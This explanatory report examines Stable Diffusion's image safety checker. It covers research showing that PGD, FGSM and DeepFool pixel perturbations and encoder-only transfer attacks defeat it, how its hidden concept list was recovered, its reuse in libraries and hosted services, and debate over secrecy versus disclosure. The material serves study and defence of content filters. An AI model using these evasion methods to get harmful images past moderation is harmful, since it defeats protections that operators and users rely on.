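Under PGD, the checker did not get a single image right. Each figure is an average over 1,500 draws, so one correct verdict would have raised it to 0.001. FGSM, which takes a single step, was much less effective and left 60 percent of the verdicts on real-world images intact. This difference would be expected if the encoder's response is far from linear. DeepFool fooled the checker more often than it fooled any other classifier in the table.

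The checker's near-perfect score under random noise shows that slight graininess won't change its verdicts, but it is not evidence that the checker can resist a deliberate attack. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes conditions under which a small, deliberately chosen change makes a classifier err, while the chance that a random change does so shrinks exponentially with the number of input values. In its experiments, finding a random change that altered the verdict took many attempts and much stronger noise than the smallest successful attack. A developer who tested only with random noise could easily mistake a vulnerable filter for a safe one.

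For the same reason, the average scores that Qu and colleagues report overstate the classifiers' robustness. The checker's average on real-world images is 0.413, but this includes the result for random noise. The average for the three attacks alone is 0.217, and an attacker who can choose the method would choose PGD. Under PGD, the four CLIP-based classifiers did no better than NudeNet in any way that would matter to an attacker. The averages do support Qu and colleagues' conclusion that building on a large pretrained model such as CLIP makes a classifier more robust than training a small one from scratch, as NudeNet's developers did.

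FGSM fooled the checker and most of the other classifiers more often on AI-generated images than on real-world ones. Based on four of the five conventional classifiers, Qu and colleagues found that classifiers were less confident about AI-generated images, so a small change was more likely to push those images across the decision boundary. The checker may have been the one they left out, because it doesn't output probabilities, but the explanation would make sense for it too if generated images tend to score closer to its thresholds.

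### What the test leaves open

The attacks work by raising or lowering a single number. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, that number is usually a standard measure of error computed from them. The checker instead has 17 scores, each with its own threshold. Qu and colleagues give only general formulas for the attacks in their appendix and don't explain how they combined the scores into one number.

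The choice matters because it should be easier to get a harmless picture blocked than to get a blocked picture through. An attacker can cause the first error by raising just one of the 17 scores above 0, but the second requires bringing every positive score down to 0 or below while keeping the rest there. Many of the concepts have similar meanings, so lowering one score probably lowers several others, which narrows the difference in difficulty.

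The published results don't separate these errors, and the samples may have contained far more of one kind of picture than the other. UnsafeBench has only 510 real-world images in its sexual category, and the checker's F1 score of 0.833 implies it classified at most about 410 of them correctly. A sample of 500 must therefore have included pictures from other categories. The checker had probably been right to let many of these through, so the FGSM and DeepFool results may mainly reflect how easily an attacker can get harmless pictures blocked. But PGD changed every verdict, so that attack worked in both directions if the samples contained both kinds of picture.

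A more important limitation is that Qu and colleagues altered the image files directly. Users of an image-generation service can't normally do this, because the checker examines the picture before they receive it. They can choose the prompt and, on some services, supply a starting picture, but the generator redraws that picture. To use this attack, they would have to make the generator produce a precise pattern of tiny changes, and the experiment doesn't show that they could.

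The results are more relevant to a website that uses the checker to screen pictures its users upload, since those users control every pixel. But the website may compress or resize the file before checking it, which could disturb the pattern. The experiment shows that the checker is very fragile, but not that people can easily exploit this on every service that runs it.

### Why the hidden words don't matter

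In a later copy of the checker's code from Hugging Face (2023), the concepts appear only as numbered vectors, so the phrases they stand for can't affect the gradient. An attacker who wrongly believed that concept 5 stood for bicycles would compute the same changes to the image as someone who knew the real phrase.

Hiding the words delayed outsiders who wanted to know what the checker covered, but it did nothing to prevent a pixel attack, because the files people downloaded to run the checker contained everything the attack needs.

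Keeping the vectors secret might have helped a little. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked LAION's detector of sexual images, which uses the same CLIP model as the checker. The detector recognized 99.6 percent of the unsafe images in their test without an attack, and 0 percent under an attack with full access to it.

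They then tried an attack that used the public encoder but no knowledge of the classifier on top of it. The attack moved the embedding of an unsafe image toward the embeddings of harmless ones. Even with its classifier hidden, the detector recognized only 28.2 percent of the unsafe images, and a better attack might have lowered that figure. Croce and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, about three times as much as Qu and colleagues, so the figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

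This weakness also affects other models that depend on CLIP's embeddings, because adversarial inputs can shift those embeddings considerably, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues note. As long as the checker's encoder is public, keeping the vectors and thresholds secret can offer only partial protection. The developers could not have kept them secret if they wanted people to run the checker on their own computers. A company that runs the checker only on its own servers could use private vectors and thresholds, but its users would still know the encoder.

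### Classifiers that are harder to fool

LLaVA and InstructBLIP were more robust than the small classifiers. They answer in words, and a separate language model sorts each answer into safe or unsafe. Qu and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA on their labeled images. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 0.926 on held-out UnsafeBench images and 0.886 on a separate set of AI-generated images.

These scores are surprisingly high, since the additional training did not include adversarial images and LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, like the classifiers that failed. The model may be more robust, or it may just be harder to attack with these particular methods, because the attacker has to steer a written answer instead of a single score. The original LLaVA's results give some reason for caution. Its robust accuracy on real-world images was 0.712 under PGD but only 0.458 under DeepFool, with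 the same limit on pixel changes, so PGD had evidently missed many changes that would have worked.

Croce and colleagues tested the robustness of their own encoders more carefully. They gave the attack more steps, allowed larger changes and tried a method that doesn't use gradients, to make sure the attack wasn't just missing changes that would work. Until the trained version of LLaVA passes similar checks, 0.926 is best treated as an upper limit, since a better attack could only lower it.

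Developers can also train a network on adversarial images. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network that classified handwritten digits got 89.4 percent of adversarial images wrong. Another network of the same kind, trained on such images, got only 17.9 percent wrong. Training with random noise instead hardly helped, with error rates of 86 and 90 percent for the two kinds of noise they tried.

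The encoders that Croce and colleagues recommend for detecting sexual images apply this idea to CLIP. During training, a program searches for the small change to an image that moves its embedding the furthest, and the encoder learns to keep the changed image's embedding close to the one the original CLIP model gave the unchanged image. The new encoder still works with existing text embeddings because the image embeddings stay roughly in place.

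A version of ViT-L/14 trained this way already exists. In a test where a model had to pick which of two pictures was more similar to a third, OpenAI's original got every answer wrong under attack, while the retrained version got 65.4 percent right. The checker could in principle use the retrained version and keep its 17 stored vectors, but the developers would have to set the thresholds again.

Greater robustness comes with more false positives. Croce and colleagues built two detectors that classify an image by finding the most similar one in a small labeled collection. The detectors differed only in their encoders, one ordinary and one robust. Under the attack that used only the encoder, the ordinary version recognized 4.2 percent of unsafe images and the robust version 82.8 percent. Without an attack, the ordinary version wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of harmless images and the robust version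 7.8 percent.

Croce and colleagues also combined the robust detector with LAION's, treating an image as unsafe if either one flagged it. Together, the detectors caught at least 91.0 percent of unsafe images under attack, but they also flagged 10.4 percent of harmless images when there was no attack. By making small changes to harmless images, an attacker could get about nine in ten of them flagged. Croce and colleagues consider the extra errors acceptable for cleaning a training collection, where losing some harmless images does little damage, but in an image generator, users would see a black square for each of those errors.

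## Where has the checker been reused?

Stability AI stopped bundling the safety checker with new versions of Stable Diffusion three months after the first public release, but other people kept using it. Developers have attached it to newer generators, rewritten it for other programming languages and copied it into public demos. One hosting company still ran it by default in May 2026. Researchers also use it to measure how safe other systems are.

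### Why it transfers so easily

The checker needs only a finished picture, so it works with any image generator. Bumblebee's version for Elixir takes pixel values and returns a yes or a no. It maps its names for the concepts and thresholds to those in the original file, so an Elixir program can load CompVis's weights directly.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 came without the checker. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to add it, and another user, radames, posted a few lines of code that attach the old checker. Later, radames wrote that the checker probably wasn't trained on any particular version of Stable Diffusion. That is correct, but its hand-set thresholds may suit one generator's pictures better than another's.

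If harmless pictures from a new generator typically score 0.01 higher against the 17 concepts because of their style, the checker blocks more of them, just as if the special-care adjustment were applied to every picture. If the generator's sexual pictures score 0.01 lower, more of them get through. To recalibrate the checker, a developer would run it on labeled pictures from the new generator and move each threshold until the error rates were acceptable.

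Most projects download the original checker. In October 2024, the history of CompVis' checker page showed only the weights from August 2022 and the model card from that November. Anyone who loaded the checker from there got the 17 recovered sexual concepts and the 2022 thresholds, whatever generator they used it with.

Picture size can matter too. SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion, usually makes pictures 1,024 pixels wide. The checker's small copy has less than 5 percent as many pixels as the original, compared with about a fifth for the first Stable Diffusion, so more small details disappear.

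### Libraries and demos

Diffusers includes the checker in several pipelines, which are ready-made programs for generating or editing images. One of them runs Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the generator away from unsafe content while it removes noise. Hugging Face's documentation, *Safe Stable Diffusion*, describes the checker as a module that estimates whether images "could be considered offensive or harmful". A reader would expect it to detect much more than nudity and sex. By May 2026, Hugging Face had stopped testing this pipeline, but people could still use it.

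Other projects copied both the code and the description. MindSpore Lab did so when it adapted the Safe Latent Diffusion pipeline to MindSpore, another machine-learning framework. A pipeline contributed by Diffusers users and mirrored on GitVerse also imports the checker.

The checker often spreads along with a model. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-variants* has its own 1.22-gigabyte copy. One icon generator got its checker from an earlier icon generator, according to its settings file on Hugging Face. The newer generator's maker may have inherited the checker without deciding to use it.

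The Japanese company Sakana AI put the checker into at least three demos. One is EvoSDXL-JP, from April 2024. Another, Evo-Ukiyoe, is built on SDXL and makes pictures in the style of ukiyo-e, traditional Japanese woodblock prints. A third, Evo-Nishikie, turns single-color prints into multicolored ones. The demos use a modified copy of the Hugging Face (2023) checker code. The copy keeps the original sensitivity, but its main function only returns the verdicts and no longer blacks out pictures. If the checker flags a picture, Evo-Nishikie displays a warning and a white square.

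Woodblock prints are hard for the checker because its developers probably didn't choose the thresholds with such pictures in mind. Artistic nudes were often missed in UnsafeBench, so the checker may miss more in these demos than it does among photographs. Sakana AI published no error rates for it in the demos' code.

Much of this reuse was copying and pasting. Nearly the same short function appears in Sakana AI's demos, in a forum answer about SDXL, and in a change that radames proposed for a demo of SDXL-Lightning, a faster version of SDXL. The Hugging Face code for that last demo leaves the checker off unless the operator turns it on, so counting the projects that contain the checker would overstate how many run it.

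Attaching the checker by hand can also fail without an error message. In samulik's thread, the user caldwecg followed the instructions, but the program returned "None" for explicit images instead of a yes or a no. An application that treated "None" as "nothing found" would have let every picture through. Updating an old version of Diffusers fixed the problem.

One personal copy of the Hugging Face (2023) code is less sensitive. Its owner started the adjustment slightly below 0, which raises all 17 thresholds a little for ordinary pictures. The change also makes it harder for a picture to match a special-care concept, so some pictures that slightly resemble children get the weakened test instead of the stricter one. The owner also lowered the starting value in the ONNX routine, where the only effect is to weaken the test for some pictures that resemble children. The owner probably wanted fewer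 false alarms in general and didn't notice the effect on these pictures.

### What later generators came with

The table shows what came with each family of models. It doesn't include filters that hosting companies added later.

| Model family | Original checker included? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | None inside the generator |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 | No | Filtering of the training images |
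| SDXL | No, in Diffusers | Left to whoever runs the model |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | No sign of it | Unclear |
| FLUX | No sign of it | A separate filter for images and prompts |

Diffusers normally warned users when a model had no safety checker. On 24 November 2022, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (patrickvonplaten, 2022) changed the settings of Stable Diffusion 2 to suppress this warning, so the checker's absence was evidently intentional.

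Stability AI had instead removed sexual pictures from the training data. According to Fortune (2022), Emad Mostaque, who led the company, told users that it had to stop people from generating either children or pornography, because a model that could do both would likely lead to disaster. Users can easily switch off a checker, but they would have to train the model further to restore what it never learned.

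According to the model card on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, a detector from LAION scored how likely each training picture was to be unsafe. The developers first used a cutoff of 0.1, which removes many pictures that are probably harmless. For the last 155,000 training steps of version 2.1, they raised it to 0.98, which removes only pictures the detector scores as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the improvements.

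The stricter filtering in version 2.0 had mixed results. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, using Q16 and NudeNet to classify the output. For sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell only from 35 to 29 percent. Across all seven prompt categories, it was practically unchanged, at 39 and 40 percent, as expected, since the filter targeted only sexual content. In a separate test with prompts about bodies and ethnicity, the share fell from 36 to 12 percent.

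A reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the Diffusers pipeline for SDXL does not include the checker, and shows how to add the old one. In 2024, El Khader and colleagues showed violent and sexual pictures that they had made with SDXL and the checker "activated", but they would have had to attach it themselves. The violent pictures would have passed with or without the checker, but the sexual ones are evidence that it misses such content only if it was attached.

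There is no sign that Stability AI brought the checker back for Stable Diffusion 3. *When Safety Collides* (2026) tested version 3 without mentioning a bundled filter. NudeNet flagged 51.0 percent of the images version 3 generated from 500 prompts related to sexual content, compared with 67.2 percent for version 1.5. The prompts came from a safety test, so ordinary use would produce far fewer such images, but version 3 could still produce them.

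Black Forest Labs has its own filter for its FLUX family of models. The filter checks for sexual content, copyrighted material and public figures, according to aimodels-fyi's *A beginner's guide to the Flux-Content-Filter model by Lucataco on Replicate*. The version hosted on Replicate, *flux-content-filter*, takes both the picture and the prompt, and users can adjust its threshold for sexual content.

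### LAION's detector is a different classifier

The safety checker makes its decisions differently from the LAION detector, which Stability AI used to filter training data, but the two are easy to confuse. Both can use CLIP ViT-L/14, and a file in the detector's repository listed the checker's concepts in plain words. Akyon and Temizel called LAION's classifier a safety checker.

| | Safety checker | LAION's detector |
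|---|---|---|
| How it judges an embedding | Compares it with 17 phrases | Runs it through a small trained network |
| Result | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Threshold | 17 fixed values, stored with the weights | One cutoff, chosen by the user |
| Main use | Blocking generated images | Cleaning image collections |

NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* uses LAION's detector in software for preparing training data. The default cutoff is 0.5, but NVIDIA advises users to check a sample of scores and choose a cutoff that suits their own pictures. A picture that scores 0.3 would pass at the default, but the 0.1 cutoff used for Stable Diffusion 2 would have removed it. Users of the safety checker get no such advice and have no single score to adjust.

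Confusing LAION's classifier with the safety checker can lead to wrong conclusions about either one. For example, the large gender gap that Leu and colleagues found is in LAION's classifier, not the safety checker.

### Hosted services in 2026

The company fal.ai runs image generators for paying customers. In May 2026, nearly four years after the CompVis checker's release, fal.ai's page for *Stable Diffusion XL* still listed it as the default checker, although that generator had not come with it. Customers could choose a custom vision transformer instead or turn the check off.

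Replicate also added the checker to SDXL. A modified version of its code, *predict_deprecated.py* on GitHub, loads the checker from Replicate's servers and returns only the pictures the checker doesn't flag. If the checker flags every picture, the program reports an error and suggests trying again.

Replicate's *Safety checking* says that the checkers for SDXL and FLUX prevent "nudity, violence, and other unsafe content". If Replicate's hosted SDXL uses the checker in this code, the claim about violence is wrong, because none of the 17 concepts describes violence.

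Replicate acknowledges that its checkers sometimes block harmless pictures, and lets API customers turn them off so they can use their own filter. One user, lucataco93, uploaded a version of Replicate's SDXL without the filter, citing false positives when training LoRAs, which are small sets of added weights that teach a model a new subject or style. Pictures made with a LoRA may differ a lot from the original model's, so thresholds set in 2022 may not work well for them.

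People can also run the CompVis checker by itself on Replicate, but its page there showed only 576 runs. Checking one picture there cost about 2.4 cents, nearly six times as much as generating one with lucataco93's copy of SDXL. Running the checker in the same program as the generator makes more sense, and most projects do this.

By March 2026, Replicate was recommending newer moderation tools, including a dedicated image classifier, a Llama Guard model for images with accompanying text, and the FLUX filter for broader policies. Other companies leave the decision to the customer. In April 2026, for example, Runware had content checking off by default for a version of SDXL.

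### A measuring instrument in research

Some researchers compare new classifiers with the checker, and others use it to judge how many unsafe images a generator produces. Both uses can give misleading results when a study includes content the checker doesn't cover.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* uses the checker as a baseline under the name "CLIP-Distance", next to LAION's detector, which it calls "CLIP-Classifier". One of its test sets has 237 safe pictures and 205 unsafe ones, which show nudity, violence or blood, or firearms. If a third of the unsafe pictures show nudity, the checker would miss the other 137, so its accuracy would be only 69 percent even if it made no other mistakes. The safe pictures have no people in them, which probably helps the checker, since its false positive rate in Leu and colleagues' audit was lowest on such pictures.

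When researchers use the checker to evaluate safety methods, its narrow scope can make one method look very effective and another useless, even if both remove the same number of unsafe pictures. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures, of which 200 are sexual, 200 violent and 600 harmless. If the checker catches 80 percent of the sexual pictures and flags 1.2 percent of the rest, it flags about 170. Two methods each remove half of the unsafe pictures, one by replacing all the sexual pictures with harmless ones and the other by doing the same with the violent ones. The first lowers the number flagged to about 12, while the second leaves it at about 170.

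False positives distort the results even in a study limited to sexual content. If a share p of the pictures is sexual, and the checker catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is

r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a safety method lowers the true rate of sexual pictures from 10 percent to 1 percent. With r = 0.80 and f = 0.047, the false positive rate from one of the audit's web collections, the measured rate falls from 12.2 to 5.5 percent, so the method appears to have removed only 55 percent of the sexual pictures instead of 90 percent. Even a perfect method would leave a measured rate of 4.7 percent. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which aimed to measure small changes, rejected the checker as a measurement tool for this reason.

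The checker's errors may also differ between the two measurements. A method that adds scenery or makes explicit figures smaller could lower the measured rate by diluting the sexual content without removing it. These studies also judge AI-generated images, on which the checker has a lower F1 score than on real-world images.

The checker can affect a study even when a different classifier judges the images. The default Stable Diffusion 1 pipeline replaces blocked images with black ones, which the other classifier will probably count as safe, so the generator looks safer than it is. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeGuider* that version 1.4 came out without any built-in safety measures, although its public release included the checker. They probably mean measures inside the generator, since they list the checker among external filters. Readers need to know whether a published rate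 of unsafe images describes the generator alone or the full release, including the checker.

Many newer studies use the classifiers NudeNet and Q16 instead of the safety checker. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) generated three images for each of thousands of prompts, then used NudeNet to detect sexual content and Q16 for other categories. *When Safety Collides* counts an image as harmful if either classifier flags it. Using both covers far more than the safety checker does, but it adds Q16's false positives. When *Safe Latent Diffusion* applied its strongest setting to Stable Diffusion 2, the two classifiers still flagged 10 percent of the images, which was roughly Q16's false positive rate.

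Studies that use NudeNet can also count different things. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitals as inappropriate nudity, while *When Safety Collides* counted any exposed body part that NudeNet detected with a probability above 0.5. The second rule gives higher rates for the same pictures, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

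## Was it right to hide the list of blocked concepts?

The people who released the checker gave two reasons for publishing its concepts only as vectors. In the model's documentation, natolambert wrote that hiding the concepts would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the developers, the developers said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

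The developers hid both the exact words and what the filter covered. They could have spared readers crude language by leaving out the words and still saying that the filter looked only for nudity and sex. Hiding both was necessary only to keep attackers ignorant, so only that reason could justify it.

### Keeping attackers in the dark

Hiding the list protected it from reverse-engineering for only a few weeks. The main search took about a minute, and LAION's repository had the list in plain words. Two years later, CompVis still had not replaced the concepts. If the checker's security had depended on the hidden words, the developers should have changed them once they became public, as people change a stolen password.

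Swire (2001) explains in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that hidden defenses work best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't share what they learn. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it knows where it is and can tell others. Mass-market software meets none of the three conditions, because hackers can attack their own copies as often as they like and post the results online.

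The safety checker is an extreme case because attackers can run their own copy and test it as often as they like. Since the code is open, they can also read all 17 scores after each attempt.

In *Swire on Disclosure*, a comment on a later version of Swire's argument, Shostack (2004) warned that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Defenders who guess too low make bad decisions, such as counting on a secret to last for weeks. The checker's developers may have underestimated this too, perhaps because 768 numbers look much harder to decode than they are.

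Attackers also had little use for the hidden words. People running the model at home could turn the checker off, pixel attacks needed only the vectors, and adding harmless detail to a picture got it past the checker without any knowledge of the list.

### Sparing users explicit words

The second reason is better, because many people who open a code file don't want to read a list of pornographic terms, and some of the model's early users were children. Rando and colleagues called this a valid point but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it.

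The developers could have protected these readers without keeping the list secret, for example by putting it in a separate file behind a warning. Rando and colleagues did something similar in their paper, putting the full list in the last appendix and a warning before the links to explicit images.

A summary of what the filter blocks would have been even simpler, and it would have satisfied the user who asked for broad hints in the discussion of natolambert's documentation. A follow-up comment asked two other Hugging Face users for more information, but the thread contains no answer.

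The lack of an official answer still affected research two years later. In their 2024 audit, Leu and colleagues treated the concepts as unrevealed and had to guess why the checker blocked donuts and sausages. With Rando and colleagues' online notebook, the auditors could have looked up which phrase each donut image matched, then tested whether raising the threshold for that phrase removed the error.

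By then the list was public, but people had to know where to look for it. Someone determined to get around the filter had a strong reason to search for it. The auditors, who were studying three classifiers at once, apparently relied on the official description instead. The secrecy therefore hindered people trying to measure the checker's errors more than it hindered attackers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

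Rando and colleagues base their case for disclosure on a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Its users keep only a short key secret, which they can easily change if the enemy learns it. If they relied on a secret design instead, they would have to replace the whole system everywhere once the enemy learned the design.

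Under Kerckhoffs's rule, designers should assume that the enemy knows a system's design and keep only the key secret. A checker that runs entirely on the user's computer has no key, and its list of blocked concepts is part of the design. The list is short and separate from the program, as a key is, but a cipher key can be any random number, while the checker's phrases have to describe what the developers want to block. If they replaced "nude" after a leak, the new word would have to mean nearly the same thing, and an attacker could find it with the same dictionary.

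This argument shows that the secrecy was weak, but not that publishing the list would have helped. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of Swire's later article from 2004, whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It helps defenders most when there are many outside users, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can make all users install a better defense.

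Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and build a product with it, so the developers couldn't have shared the list privately with every deployer. Deployers also had practical uses for the list. For example, a company illustrating breast-cancer leaflets would have seen that several blocked concepts were body parts, and could have expected the checker to replace medically useful pictures with black squares.

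### The risk of censorship

Rando and colleagues also warned that someone could use hidden concepts for censorship. A distributor would only have to add an 18th vector, computed from the name of a politician or a protest movement, and extend the list of thresholds. The program would black out matching pictures and log its usual warning about NSFW content. A user who opened the file would see another row of 768 numbers that looked much like the other 17.

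The real list contained nothing like this. Rando and colleagues made the same criticism of closed models, noting that OpenAI had described DALL·E's filter only in general terms and that this had led to suspicions of censorship. Their source for those suspicions is a Twitter post by Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, had just released a model with a hidden list.

GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, had a hidden list of blocked words that did include political terms. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University found the list in 2021. It had 1,170 words, stored as hashes. According to NYU's *Banned*, it contained offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassing the company more than to protect users.

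Even without a political motive, Copilot's hidden list caused trouble for ordinary users. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an archived GitHub discussion, one user reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions when code contained words like "gender" or "sex", which are common in programs that process personal data. The user filed this as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". With a published list, programmers would have known that the tool was working as intended and could have argued about whether "gender" belonged on the list.

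### A list with a better reason for secrecy

Germany's agency for media harmful to young people (BPjM) kept a secret list of about 3,000 web addresses, which it supplied for use in search engines and home routers. Like Copilot's words, the addresses were stored as hashes. In July 2014, an anonymous hacker published the recovered list and explained the method to the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*.

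The hacker first tried two sites likely to be on the list and varied the form of the address until the hashes matched. This showed that the agency had removed "www" and hashed the rest of the domain separately from the page's path. Extracting the list and working out this format took about two evenings. The hacker then collected large lists of domains over several months and checked each one. In Motherboard's *Germany Is Threatening the New GeoCities Over a Secret Censorship List*, Drake, of the web host Neocities, said that the possible answers were all existing websites.

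The agency had a stronger reason for secrecy than the checker's developers did. Readers can use a list of addresses to find the blocked material, some of which may be illegal, whereas they could have guessed that the checker's list contained "nude" and "porn". A German youth-protection commission threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint for linking to the agency's list, claiming that this made child pornography available. The site removed the link. The hacker knew of no child pornography at the listed addresses, but had given up visiting the sites one by one. The authorities also pursued Neocities, which had hosted the list. Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) reports that Neocities complied under protest.

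The published list contained many dead sites and some that the agency had no good reason to block. The hacker blamed the secrecy, arguing that nobody could check the entries. This is plausible, although long public lists also go out of date. Swire predicts this kind of secrecy, because government agencies face no competition and have strong incentives to hide more than is good for security.

A more recent German case supports the hacker's explanation. Internet providers there block websites accused of piracy, and they broke their own rules by keeping some domains on their list after those sites had stopped linking to pirated content. According to TorrentFreak's *Homebrew Transparency Portal Reveals Needlessly Blocked ‘Pirate’ Sites* (2024), this became known only after a 17-year-old developer published the list.

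The checker's list is too short to accumulate thousands of outdated entries, but it also had faults that outside readers could have caught. Anyone reading the 17 phrases would have noticed that none covered violence, and might have asked why two of the three special-care concepts described girls and none described boys.

### Where secrecy can help

Swire doesn't claim that hiding a defense is always useless. Obscurity has some practical value against the many attackers who follow instructions they don't understand and give up when a step fails. Similarly, someone using a hosted image generator might not look for gaps in its filter, but would try a violent prompt after reading that the filter ignored violence.

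Hiding the list did little to make the safety checker harder to evade. A user could have found out in a single attempt that violent pictures got through. Knowing the exact words on the list would have helped even less, because the checker examines the picture, not the prompt. The list is more useful for evading a word filter such as Copilot's, because a user who knows which word is blocked can misspell or replace it.

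Secrecy works better when the whole filter stays on a company's server. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected to Swire that an attacker can run any program as often as needed. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on someone else's system, where access may be limited. If the vectors never leave the server, outsiders can't compare them with a dictionary. The company can also watch for repeated failures and change its thresholds from time to time, much as Swire's landowner fills in old pits and digs new ones.

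Users of a hosted service can still discover roughly what its filter covers by requesting pictures of many subjects. If the service uses a public encoder, they can also attack that encoder without knowing the thresholds. Keeping the whole filter on a server also makes censorship harder to detect, because outsiders can't inspect the vectors. The best policy for a hosted service is probably to publish the filter's blocked categories and error rates and keep only the vectors and thresholds private. Deployers and users would then know what the filter does, and attackers would learn little more than they could from a few attempts.

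### What the paper recommended

Rando and colleagues ended by recommending that developers of both open and closed models document their safety measures and keep a public, regularly updated record of known failures, like the catalogs of security flaws in ordinary software. They also recommended that every team behind a popular model have a formal security policy and a contact for people who find problems.

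They favored releasing models in stages, although they expected users to dislike the wait. The checker arrived so late in Stable Diffusion's own research stage that the researchers with early access had almost no time to test it.

Their last recommendation was to build safety into the design. They thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter.

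The developers only partly acted on the call for documentation. A model card was added to CompVis's page in November 2022, but it doesn't list any test results or known failures. A copy of CompVis's *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives the checker's use as identifying NSFW images. Leu and colleagues define that term as usually covering sexual, violent or otherwise offensive content, so a reader of the card could still have expected the checker to block violence. The separate filter for the later FLUX models has a clearer public description.

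Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, but there is no evidence that the paper prompted this. It is unclear how far later releases adopted the paper's other recommendations, such as a public record of failures or a longer research stage.

The results for Stable Diffusion 2 only weakly support the claim that filtering the training data works much better than checking the output. On sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell by about a sixth. The old checker probably caught a larger share than that for people who left it on, though the filtered data was the only protection left for those who turned it off.
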